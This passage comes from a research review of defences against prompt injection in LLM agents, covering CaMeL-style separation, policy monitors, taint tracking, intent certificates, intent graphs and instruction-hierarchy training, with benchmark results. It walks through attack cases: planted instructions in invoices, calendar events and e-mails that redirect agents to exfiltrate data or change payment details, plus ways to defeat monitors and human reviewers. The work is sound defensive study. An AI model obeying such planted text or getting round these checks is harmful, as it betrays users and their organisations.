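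*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains the design with a short plan for messaging a colleague, Bob, whose address appears in a chat channel. The privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a small program in a restricted form of Python that reads the channel, has the quarantined model extract Bob's address, and sends a message to that address. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. The address goes into a variable that the privileged model never reads, so an instruction hidden in the channel can't reach the model that plans.

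It could still change the address, so the interpreter tags every value with its sources and the parties allowed to read it. (CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, though they describe data and are not capabilities in Hardy's sense.) Before each tool call, a policy written as ordinary code checks the tool, the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

In the bookkeeping case, the request "summarise the week's invoices" would produce a program that reads and summarises them but has no step that edits a supplier's record. The planted line would be read too late to add one. The request "process this week's invoices and update any changed details" is harder to protect, because the program would include the edit and the planted line could supply the account number. Only a policy that refuses account numbers taken from incoming invoices would stop the fraud.

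The restrictions make agents somewhat less useful. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) cites results from AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 agent tasks with planted instructions, on which CaMeL solved 77% of tasks and an undefended system solved 84%.

### What later work found in CaMeL

Several later papers have looked for places where the separation fails. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found a leak outside the part of CaMeL that tracks tags. The interpreter runs inside an ordinary Python loop that retries failed programs, and nothing tracks the information that passes through that loop.

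Plans that branch create another weakness. A plan might pay an invoice today if the quarantined model classifies it as urgent, and next month otherwise. Even if the account and amount both come from trusted records, text from a stranger can then determine when the firm pays. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows formally that tags which follow data but ignore such branches are not enough for every plan. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to close this channel, but the paper's analysis does not model that mode.

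Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, studied what happens when agents protected by CaMeL give work to each other. They built a system in which a coordinating agent uses one agent to query a database and another to send messages, and told the coordinator to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction. It did not change the coordinator's plan, but the coordinator pasted the summary, which included the instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the instruction and added a step that e-mailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

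The proposed remedy sends trusted instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On a version of AgentDojo extended to several agents, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL independently, and 0.0% with separate channels. The flaw is real, but protecting each agent individually already stopped nearly all the attacks on this benchmark. The tests used no policies on values, so they measure only whether attackers could change the agents' plans.

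Nikolaou and colleagues address a different limitation. CaMeL checks each call when the program reaches it, so a long job may fail at its last step because nobody obtained an approval that the policy required. CaMeLoT translates the program into a finite set of states and checks every path through them before any tool runs. One of its rules is

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

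AG means "in every state on every path", and a tainted value is one derived from untrusted content. The rule therefore rejects any plan in which untrusted content could determine the recipient or amount of a payment. When a plan fails, CaMeLoT gives the planning model the offending path and prompts it to repair the plan. Because the translation simplifies loops, CaMeLoT can reject safe plans.

### Fixed rules, human approval and taint tracking together

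Taint tracking means marking data from untrusted sources, and anything derived from it, so that later checks can treat it differently. In November 2026, Aljumaily and colleagues compared it with fixed rules and human approval in one simulated workplace with 13 tasks and 12 tools. They built four monitors of increasing strictness. The strictest permits only the operations and values that the current task needs, and blocks confidential data from leaving.

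They first tested the monitors' code against 33 attack variants, many of which disguised a harmful argument, for instance by hiding a second command behind a permitted one. They then ran two small open-weights models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, through 156 attack episodes for each defence.

| Check outside the model | Attack variants admitted, of 33 | Attacks that succeeded, 1.5B model | Attacks that succeeded, 7B model |
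|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 66% | 86% |
| List of permitted tools | 27 | 42% | 67% |
| Simple checks on values | 18 | 10% | 21% |
| Hardened checks on values | 6 | 9% | 22% |
| Permissions tied to the task | 1 | 1% | 8% |

With the strictest monitor in place, the models still proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of episodes. The few attacks that got past the monitor all came from one task, in which the agent had permission to write a status report and the attacker had it write a false one. The tool and the destination were both correct, so a stricter check on arguments would not have helped. With the smaller model, the monitor also raised the completion rate on ordinary tasks from 50% to 71%, because it stopped unauthorised calls that the model made without any attacker.

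These numbers somewhat overstate the strictest monitor's performance, because its permissions are the same list that the study used to judge whether an action was authorised. It was therefore bound to do well on the attacks that list covers. The study also fixed the planted instructions in advance, which explains why the hardened checks did no better than the simple ones with real models. The hardened checks do better only against an attacker who tries different disguises.

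The results on taint tracking and human approval come entirely from simulation. Aljumaily and colleagues assumed a fully compromised model and scored the worst action in each episode from 0 to 10, with 10 the most harmful. The strictest monitor alone kept the average at 0.69. Sending permitted actions to a human reviewer whenever the session had touched untrusted content lowered it to 0.26 and required about 0.57 approval requests per ordinary task. A reviewer with no monitor scored 10, because the attacker could repeat a request until the reviewer made a mistake. Refusing everything after the first request in an episode reduced that score to about 2.3. The reviewer's error rate is an assumption, so the figures illustrate how repeated requests undermine human review but not how quickly this would happen in a real office.

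### Who writes the policy?

All these designs need somebody to decide what the agent may do. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) argue that writing correct policies takes security expertise, and that a policy fixed in advance often doesn't fit what the agent needs. Gaps in the rules also increased harm in a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues. The harm score rose from 0.69 to 1.62 when they randomly removed a fifth of the rules from their strictest monitor, and to 3.21 when they removed two-fifths.

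Open-ended tasks are harder still. If a user asks an agent to do whatever a colleague's e-mail requests, the steps themselves come from untrusted text. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) concedes that designs with two separated models can't solve tasks like this. Some researchers accept this limit in exchange for security. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper whose patterns deliberately prevent agents "from solving arbitrary tasks".

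Other researchers derive a new policy for each task. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use a language model to draft the policy and ordinary code to enforce it. In their example, the user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an e-mail from Alice. The drafting model sees only this request and the available tools, and permits a search for that one e-mail. The to-do list turns out to ask for a summary of recent mail, posted to Slack, so the model proposes a wider policy. Progent then compares the two policies. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

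A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

that is, when it allows nothing that the old one did not. An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind, makes the comparison. Anything wider needs approval. One of the recent e-mails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the drafting model falls for it and proposes to allow the forwarding, the solver flags the change as an expansion.

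On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% while agents completed about as many tasks as before. The test assumed a careless user who approved every expansion of the policy. The initial policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5%, and careful human review of every policy reduced it to zero. Only 6% of updates needed approval. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), an independent test with an open-weight model, also found that attack success stayed low when the attacker adapted to the defence.

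Progent breaks Mellafe Zuvic's rule because a model writes its policy. Shi and colleagues limit the danger by having the model draft the first policy before it sees any untrusted text. CapScope, the system for coding agents presented in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), takes the same precaution. It limits the authority available for the whole task before it reads any of the project's files, and sub-agents get their authority from within that limit. Progent's later policy updates are less well protected. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent still relies on a model to filter malicious instructions out of tool results when it revises the policy.

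The solver addresses part of this objection because it catches any new permission. But it only compares sets of calls and doesn't check whether the values in them are correct. If the bookkeeper had approved edits to any supplier's bank details, a planted line could lead the model to narrow the policy to the attacker's account number, and Progent would accept the change as a reduction. The broad approval already allowed that account number, so the change would give the attacker no new permissions.

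MiniScope keeps language models out of the decision altogether. It takes the scopes that services such as Gmail already publish for OAuth and ranks them by the operations each one allows. A scope that allows everything another does, and more, ranks above it. The agent submits a plan, and MiniScope finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers it. In simplified form, it chooses x_v = 1 for each scope v it requests and 0 for the rest, so as to

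minimise Σ cost(v) · x_v, with at least one chosen scope covering every call in the plan.

A scope's weight depends on how many operations it allows. This calculation is needed because services often offer several routes to the same operation. In Google Calendar, for example, 24 of the 37 operations are available through more than one branch of the hierarchy. When Zhu and colleagues had language models choose the smallest set of permissions instead, commercial models chose correctly 70–83% of the time and open ones 20–34%.

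MiniScope then asks the user to refuse the new permissions or to allow them once, for the session, or always. It keeps the user's real credentials and attaches them only to calls that the granted permissions cover. In one example, the user asks for a reply to an e-mail about next week's event, and that e-mail contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so MiniScope has to request full access to the mailbox, and the user notices and refuses. The checks added 1–6% to the running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60% by type of user.

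Which set of scopes is "cheapest" depends on a judgement about how to measure cost. If cost is based on the number of operations, a scope with many harmless operations can look worse than one with a single dangerous operation, though developers can substitute their own costs. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) also notes that MiniScope's designers do not discuss whether the best set is unique.

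A larger limitation is that MiniScope checks permissions only as finely as the service defines them. Zhu and colleagues state that it does not stop an attack that uses the same tool with different arguments. Once the bookkeeper had granted a coarse "edit supplier records" scope for the session, the assistant could change the account number without another permission prompt. Zhu and colleagues suggest adding finer controls, which for a changed bank account would mean something like ScopeGate's list of verified numbers. Someone at the firm would have to keep that list up to date.

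## The case for comparing each action with the user's intent

Suppose a user asks an agent to "send the Q3 summary to my manager", and the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory instead. The agent is allowed to send e-mail and the company trusts the directory, so a check on the tool or on the address's origin finds nothing wrong. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) calls such a value "trusted-but-unauthorized". It can come from an outdated directory, an old message thread or a document that an insider planted. In the paper's tests, a defence that checked only where values came from stopped none of the 50 attacks that swapped in a wrong value from trusted material.

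Cases like this lead some researchers to argue that authorisation has to consider purpose as well as permission. Surapani and colleagues would have a system check "for what task" an agent is using its authority, as well as whose authority it is. A firm may reasonably let an agent both read and export its records, but a user who says "show me this period's records" has given the agent no reason to export them.

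### Purpose in older databases

Database researchers built access control around purpose long before language models, because privacy policies more often limit what a company may use data for than who may open it. *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2005) describes a model in which each piece of data has a label stating its intended use. *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems* (Byun and Li) gives a fuller account, in which every request also has an access purpose, and the system allows the request only if that purpose falls under the intended ones. Purposes form a tree, so permission for marketing also covers direct marketing. A label can also forbid a purpose, and this overrides any permission. For example, a company might bar the use of records about children under 13 for marketing.

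Finding out the real purpose of a request is the hard part. Byun and Li say this "is not trivial", and they infer the purpose from the person's role in the organisation, together with facts about the role and the system at that moment. This is reasonable for a billing clerk but works less well for an agent, which "doesn't have a job function in any meaningful sense", according to an article from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The article describes companies where one agent identity served eight workflows of very different risk, all with the same standing permissions.

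An agent's purpose therefore has to come from somewhere other than its role. The system can require the agent to state a purpose, or a component that the attacker can't reach can derive one from the user's message.

### Asking the agent for its reason

AIAM-1, a draft specification that AEGIS (2026) published in April, requires the agent to submit an intent claim with every action. Its authorisation rule has three inputs:

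decision = f(identity, action, intent context)

The agent makes its claim in the intent context, which AEGIS defines as a structured record of the goal the action serves, what prompted the action, why the agent chose it, what outcome the agent expects and which earlier actions the action builds on. In the worked example, a security-monitoring agent notices that one computer has made 2,847 address lookups in five minutes, compared with the usual 120. It proposes to fetch network records, cites its goal of sorting security alerts, and states that it expects to retrieve 24 hours of data and modify nothing.

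A gateway outside the model then decides whether to allow the action. In AEGIS, the gateway first verifies the agent's identity. It then checks that the claim refers to an active goal, that the expected outcome fits the goal's scope and restrictions, and that the agent has permission for the operation. Finally, it compares the identity, action and claim with a set of policy rules, and refuses if no rule allows the combination. The gateway refuses an agent that lacks permission even if its reason is good, and an agent can't use one claim for two actions.

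Since an agent may submit a false claim, AEGIS recommends further comparisons, of which an implementation should use at least one:

- **The action's parameters.** A claim of "read-only query" does not fit a call that writes data.
- **Past behaviour.** An agent that has submitted 500 claims about telemetry queries and suddenly wants to change a configuration is unusual.
- **The outcome.** After the action, the system compares the result with the one the agent predicted. Repeated mismatches suggest false claims or poor judgement.
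- **Stated confidence.** The system tracks whether actions that the agent was confident about turn out as expected.

The bookkeeping assistant could pass all of these checks. Suppose its declared goal is to maintain supplier records and report on invoices. On Friday it calls the new account number a "routine supplier update". The goal covers such updates, the call does update a supplier, and Monday's address corrections make the edit look normal. The outcome also matches the one declared. A goal limited to Friday's summary would expose the edit, but the goal in AEGIS's own example appears to last a whole quarter. The narrower goal would also provide most of the protection itself, so the assistant's explanation would add little.

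AEGIS's main illustration has a similar weakness. Its legitimate and injected queries differ in more than intent, though it presents them as otherwise identical. The injected query covers every computer for a full year and sends the results to an outside e-mail address, so a rule about parameters would be enough to stop it. The sample policies also search the claim for fixed phrases. One allows a query if the expected outcome contains "no data modification", which an attacker can easily write. The legitimate query contains "no modification" instead, so that policy, read literally, would not allow it.

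AEGIS acknowledges that intent claims are "assertions, not proofs" and describes its model as "detective and cost-raising", with prevention only a by-product. It considers eight kinds of threat, including an agent that queries patient records with a hospital's authority and exports them with a research institute's, but rates the remaining risk as "high" only for intent spoofing. A skilled attacker can produce a claim that fits the goal, the parameters and the agent's history, and the text that plants the action can also supply the claim. The two full remedies AEGIS identifies are a verifiable record of the model's reasoning, which is not yet feasible for language models, and a check on the action that works whether or not the claim is true.

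AIAM-1 is a version 0.1 specification from a single organisation. It covers only deployments inside one organisation and excludes performance benchmarks.

### Certificates derived from the user's message

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) starts with what the user wrote, called the expressed intent, and doesn't ask the agent for a reason. A classifier, which may be a language model or a set of rules, interprets the message to produce the inferred intent. The authorised intent is the part of that interpretation that the firm's existing policy permits. A gateway writes the result to an intent certificate, a short-lived record of the kinds of action allowed, the resources involved and the largest permissible effect. Attachments, web pages, tool results and the agent's memory can't contribute to the certificate.

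The central rule is

P_session ⪯ P_static

where P_static is what the firm's policy lets the agent do at any time, P_session is what it may do for this request, and ⪯ means "no more permissive than". A certificate can narrow the agent's permissions and never widen them. If an attacker corrupts the classifier, the certificate may fail to narrow anything, but it can't grant a permission that the firm withheld. In the bookkeeping case, Monday's approval would still be part of the firm's policy on Friday. The certificate for "summarise the week's invoices" would allow reading and summarising, so the gateway would hide the editing tool from the model and refuse any attempt to call it anyway.

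Hiding tools is not enough when the user needs the tool and the attacker changes a value. Zhu and Wang give the example of a user who asks for "a new entry for yesterday with amount 23.50". A correct certificate would contain:

- **Kind of action:** create.
- **Effect:** a draft of a single record, for a person to review.
- **Amount:** no more than 23.50 + ε, where ε is a small tolerance.

The agent then proposes an entry for 2350. Since 2350 is greater than 23.50 + ε, the gateway must refuse or ask the user to clarify, and it must not save the entry as a draft. An upper limit would not catch an entry for 2.35. The defence also depends on the classifier having copied the amount into the certificate. If the classifier recorded only "create one entry", the gateway has no limit to compare with 2350. Payment mandates, in which a user signs the terms of a purchase, set limits in a similar way.

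In Zhu and Wang's design, the gateway issues several certificates for a request with several steps. If a user asks an agent to "find duplicate records, show them to me, and delete the one I approve", the gateway first issues a certificate for reading. It issues another for deletion only after the user has chosen a record.

### How well the certificates worked

Zhu and Wang first tested the gateway on 176 synthetic tasks, of which 74 were attacks or ambiguous requests. Without certificates, the gateway left an unneeded high-risk tool visible or let a mismatched action through in all 74. With certificates that Zhu and Wang had written themselves, it did neither in any of them. Neither condition produced unsafe executions, because the underlying gateway already turned risky changes into drafts. The test shows that the gateway enforces a correct certificate, but not that a model can write one.

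The 306 end-to-end trials did test that, with three open-weight models writing the certificates and planning the actions. In the 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request, the system completed no unsafe action but accepted 40 unsafe drafts. The rate of accepted unsafe drafts ranged from 0.09 to 0.27 across the models. Of the 40 drafts, 24 had inflated amounts, like the one in the 23.50 example, and certificates with weak or missing limits. In the other 16, a poisoned tool description led to a creation request that disguised a deletion. Zhu and Wang count an unsafe draft as a failure because it stays in the system, takes up a reviewer's time and may mislead them into approving it.

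The absence of unsafe executions is less impressive because the system also completed none of the 108 harmless tasks outright. It produced a reviewable draft for 36 of them, and most of the rest failed because the model wrote a malformed call. Zhu and Wang also didn't test the same models without certificates, so it is unclear how much of the safety came from the certificates and how much from the gateway's tendency to produce drafts.

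Zhu and Wang later applied stricter rules to the recorded trials. The rules put limits into a standard form and rejected certificates that had no usable limits. Unsafe drafts fell from 40 to 0, but useful drafts also fell, from 36 to 15. Zhu and Wang devised the rules after studying the failures, so the rules may do worse on new cases.

In a separate test of 55 requests, the models identified the kind of action correctly 73–85% of the time, but the exact resources only 18–58% of the time. A model can usually identify that a user wants to create something and still get the record or the quantity wrong.

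Ameur and colleagues concentrate on such details. Their system, IntentFlow, is strictest in checking arguments that determine whom or what a call reaches, such as an e-mail recipient or a file path. It uses a hand-compiled directory to translate "my manager" into an address. IntentFlow blocked all 50 attacks that used trusted but wrong values and completed all 50 matching harmless tasks. A simpler rule, which required each value to appear word for word in the request, also blocked the attacks but rejected 16 of the harmless tasks because the user had referred to a person or service by another name.

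On a broader set of 200 attacks, the attack success rate fell from 50.5% with origin checks alone to 12.0% with IntentFlow. All the remaining successful attacks changed content, such as an e-mail's subject line or the text of a file, which the user's request rarely specifies. The system was given the correct intent from the start, so these tests measure how well it compares a call with the user's intent, but not how well it would infer that intent.

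### From a request to a plan

Users rarely name every operation a task needs, so *AgentTracer* (2026) uses a knowledge base to map a vague goal to specific operations and targets. In *MetaPermit* (2026), a model labels each tool as directly fulfilling the request, necessary for it, merely helpful or irrelevant. The software treats the call as a mismatch if it can't read the model's answer.

Another approach is to write out the expected steps before the agent reads any outside text. In *PlanGuard*, Gong and Deng (2026) use a separate model to list the expected tool calls, based only on the user's instruction and the available tools. Ordinary code then blocks any tool not on the list. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 attacks on agents with tools, this reduced the attack success rate from 72.8% to zero. The original rate was high partly because Gong and Deng told the agent to obey any command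 it found in a tool's results.

Exact matching of arguments also blocked 27–38% of harmless actions, sometimes over a difference as small as that between "last_week" and "lastweek". Gong and Deng added a second model to judge mismatched arguments, which cut wrongful blocks to about 1–3%. This model reads the agent's reasoning as well as the user's instruction, so the agent's account of its purpose again has some influence on the decision. The separate plan was meant to make that account unnecessary.

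### SIEVE's intent graph

An intent graph adds order and data flow to such a plan. Each node is an expected tool call, and each arrow shows which call must come before another. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SIEVE*, also record where each argument should come from. There are three possibilities:

- **A literal value.** If the user asks for a transfer of $50, the amount must be 50.
- **A named field.** The value must match a particular field in an earlier tool's result.
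- **A whole output.** The value should come from an earlier result, but nobody can say in advance which part, as with an account number somewhere in a PDF.

Plain code approves a call if it matches exactly one expected step and every argument has the expected value. Calls that depart from the graph, or depend on a whole output, go to a second stage, which calculates a score:

S = 0.1 · relevance + 0.7 · necessity + 0.1 · source + 0.1 · (1 − risk)

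Each term lies between 0 and 1. Relevance measures how similar the agent's stated justification is to the user's request. Necessity is a language model's judgement of whether the task needs the action. Source is the reliability of the material behind the action, and risk depends on the tool. SIEVE blocks the call at 0.5 or below, approves it at 0.8 or above, and otherwise asks the user.

With these weights, the necessity judgement almost completely determines the result. If the model scores necessity at 0, the total can't exceed 0.3 and SIEVE blocks the call. If the model scores it at 1, the total is at least 0.7, so SIEVE may ask the user but can't block the call on its own. That model also receives the agent's justification, so a false explanation could affect the result here too.

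Liang and colleagues tested SIEVE on AgentLure, a benchmark whose attacks disguise harmful steps as part of the task. SIEVE reduced the attack success rate from 33.1% to 5.94%. When there was no attack, agents completed 97.5% of tasks with SIEVE and 100% without it. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 12.0% to 0.34%. When another model, given SIEVE's scoring method, rewrote each AgentLure attack once, the success rate rose only to 7.5%, though an attacker with many attempts might do better.

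Better scoring would not prevent these failures. In all 19 successful attacks, the user had told the agent to follow instructions in an outside source, and the attacker had replaced the source's content entirely. In one case, the user asked the agent to carry out the action item in a calendar event called "Introductory Meeting". The altered event contained an instruction to share a budget file with an outsider, and SIEVE approved the action. The user wanted the agent to follow the event's instructions, and SIEVE had no information indicating that the text had changed. The same problem would arise with "Process this week's invoices" if the only copy of an invoice contained the attacker's bank details.

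### What a stricter plan costs

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) measures what each part of an intent graph contributes. A model builds the graph once per task from the user's request and the full list of tools. Plain code then checks every call against it in a few millionths of a second. In one task, the user asks for the names and e-mail addresses of the other people coming to a networking event. A line planted in the event description tells the agent to send an e-mail, but the code blocks it because the graph contains only calendar and contact lookups.

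Shavit replayed recorded AgentDojo runs of an older agent based on a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The full audit reduced the attack success rate from 45.7% to 3.3%, but it flagged at least one call in 40% of harmless tasks. Flagged calls could be sent to a reviewer instead of being blocked. The table counts an attack as successful if the audit would have missed its first harmful step. By that measure, the attack success rate under the full audit is 2.0%.

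| Check | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks with a flag | Harmless tasks with a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – | – |
| Tools in the plan | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and argument limits | 4.3% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Tools, argument limits and order | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Tools and argument limits, with private lookups exempt | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |

The list of tools provides most of the protection. Enforcing the order of the tools stops few further attacks and nearly doubles the share of harmless tasks in which something is blocked, since agents often do legitimate work in a different order. Exempting lookups of the user's own data restores much of the lost usefulness without letting more attacks succeed, because an attacker usually still has to send or change something. Web page fetches can't be exempted in the same way, because the address can carry stolen data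 to an outsider.

Shavit also had a reasoning model review the calls that remained flagged after this exemption. The model received the request, the plan and the earlier calls, but no tool results, so text in a document could reach the model only if the agent had copied it into a call's arguments. The model released about a quarter of the harmless calls and none of the harmful ones, and each review took about 3.6 seconds. Shavit did not test attacks written to persuade the model.

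An intent graph can't show whether the person asking has the right to ask. Shavit simulated sessions in which an intruder took over a user's account partway through, and the audit detected the takeover no better than chance because the intruder's requests defined the new intent and the agent's actions matched them. An employee's request for everyone's salary would pass the audit for the same reason, unless a separate permission check blocked it.

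A simpler defence performed nearly as well as the graph. AgentDojo includes a filter that has a model choose the relevant tools before the agent starts, and it held attack success to 6.5% without reducing the number of tasks completed. That figure comes from live runs, whereas Shavit's replay assumes that a blocked agent neither finds another route to the harmful action nor recovers and finishes the user's task. Shavit therefore doesn't claim that the graph is better. A live trial might have shown which defence was better, but in a pilot with a newer agent based on GPT-5.2, the undefended agent never followed the planted text, though it read it in all 20 attacks, so there were no successful attacks for a defence to prevent.

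## The case for models that resist planted instructions, with people approving

If an agent reads a planted instruction and ignores it, the user is safe even without a supplier list, a certificate or an intent graph. The GPT-5.2 agent in Shavit's pilot did this every time. AI developers put much of their effort into making models behave this way. They also add classifiers that screen what the model reads and ask users to confirm risky actions.

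### What rules leave uncovered

The main argument for making the model itself resistant is that a rule can't stop anything until someone writes it, and users keep giving agents tasks that nobody foresaw. Rules on tool calls also don't prevent harm in the content of a permitted action, such as the false status report that got past the strictest monitor in the study by Aljumaily and colleagues. A model that ignored the planted text would have written a true report.

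Fixed rules can also block legitimate work. For example, a list of verified accounts blocks payment to a supplier that really has changed banks. A model with good judgement could recognise that bank details in an invoice are often used for fraud and suggest that the user phone the supplier.

In OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu argue that the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, the deception of people. In one example from 2025, an e-mail about a company restructuring told the assistant that it had "full authorization" to look up an employee's details and submit them to an outside address. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked for research on the day's e-mails. Shadwell and Spânu say that a filter placed in front of the agent usually misses such messages, because detecting them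 is "the same very difficult problem as detecting a lie", often without the necessary context.

The agent's own model has more of that context because it has the user's request as well as the e-mail. Shadwell and Spânu expect a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a human worker would. They say using such a model is not always feasible or cost-effective, and they don't propose relying on the model alone.

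### Training, screening and confirmation

Developers train models to rank instructions by source, an order known as the instruction hierarchy. The model developer's rules come first, then those of the company that deploys the agent, then the user's requests. Text that arrives through a tool has no authority of its own, even when it is worded as a command. The host program marks the source of each piece of text. During training, developers place conflicting instructions in the low-ranked text and reward the model for completing the user's task without obeying them.

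The examples have to keep up with new attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, to train an automated attacker that searches for weaknesses in its browser agent before criminals find them. When the attacker discovers a new class of successful attack, OpenAI trains an updated agent to resist it, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks*.

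Ranking alone can't settle every case, because an agent has to use the text it reads. An invoice has no authority to give the agent instructions, but it is the normal source for the amount due. The agent has to accept the amount as information and refuse the new account number, even though both appear in the same document.

Classifiers provide a second layer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs what it calls probes on tool results before the model acts on them. When a passage looks suspicious, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, adds a warning to the text the model receives. A separate classifier checks the model's proposed tool calls and blocks those that look dangerous or depart from what the user asked for.

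The last layer of defense is a person's approval. When OpenAI's Safe Url feature detects that ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, it either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of fail earlier because the model refuses.

### How often the newest models give way

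The most detailed figures come from the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. Anthropic released its successor, Fable 5.2, in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). One set of results comes from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security company that worked with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. The benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected from public competitions because they succeeded against many models. The attacks are fixed, so an attacker can't adapt them to the model being tested.

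A single prompt injection attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time against Fable 5.1, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their injection probes. Fable 5.1 was weakest when it operated a computer through the screen, where an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 4.1% of the time.

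Results on fixed attacks can go out of date quickly. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5 on an earlier version of this benchmark. By September the same model's rate was 4.8%. The set Anthropic reported on had grown by nine scenarios and 670 attacks, which probably explains most of the increase.

Anthropic warns that a model may do well on known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones, so it also reports results against Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which learns from its failures. The test covers 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan trained Shade on these same scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the newer ones. A stronger version trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of all attempts that succeeded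 when the models used extended reasoning.

| Model | Earlier attacker, no probes | Earlier attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The stronger attacker raised the rate for Opus 5 from under 3% to over 90% without any change in the model. Even with probes in place, the attacker succeeded at least once against Fable 5.1 in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic regards this as a deliberately permissive stress test, since a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's setup in advance and risks detection with every failed attempt.

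The results for Fable 5.1 include answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because a separate safeguard passes it any request that a classifier suspects of misuse for hacking. In the test with the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response, and nearly all of the 9.26% reflects its weakness. None of the attacks succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Users whose requests go to Opus 4.8 still face the higher risk, and Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

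Repeated attempts matter as much as the attacker's skill. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k

VentureBeat reported that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a screen-based test in February 2026 succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If the attempts had been independent, success would have been almost certain after 25, so they were not independent and some attacks kept failing. A buyer who sees only the single-attempt rate would still badly underestimate what a persistent attacker can do.

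OpenAI's models resist direct attacks better than indirect ones, which come through tools and outside content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, and more often on indirect attacks. According to Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026), OpenAI reported that the newer GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. These percentages can't be ranked against Anthropic's because the attacks were different.

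Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a comparison of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on the same scenarios, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each in July 2026. No attack succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Claude Code's auto mode, which combines the injection probes with the classifier for tool calls, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in the mode of OpenAI's Codex that reviews actions automatically. Without these additional safeguards, the rates were 0.09% on average for the Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so nearly all of the Claude models' protection in this test came from the models themselves. The attacks were optimised against an older Claude model and could not adapt to any of the models tested. Trajectory Labs also connected every model to the browser through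 its own software, so the test left out the safeguards in the two companies' browser extensions. OpenAI has since updated its review mode.

### Cheaper models and the meaning of an attempt

Many companies will run agents on cheaper models than these. Mellafe Zuvic summarises a sweep of 27 models in which planted text presented an unauthorised action as part of the user's task. On average, the 12 models built for low cost tried the harmful action in 60.3% of trials, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagship models.

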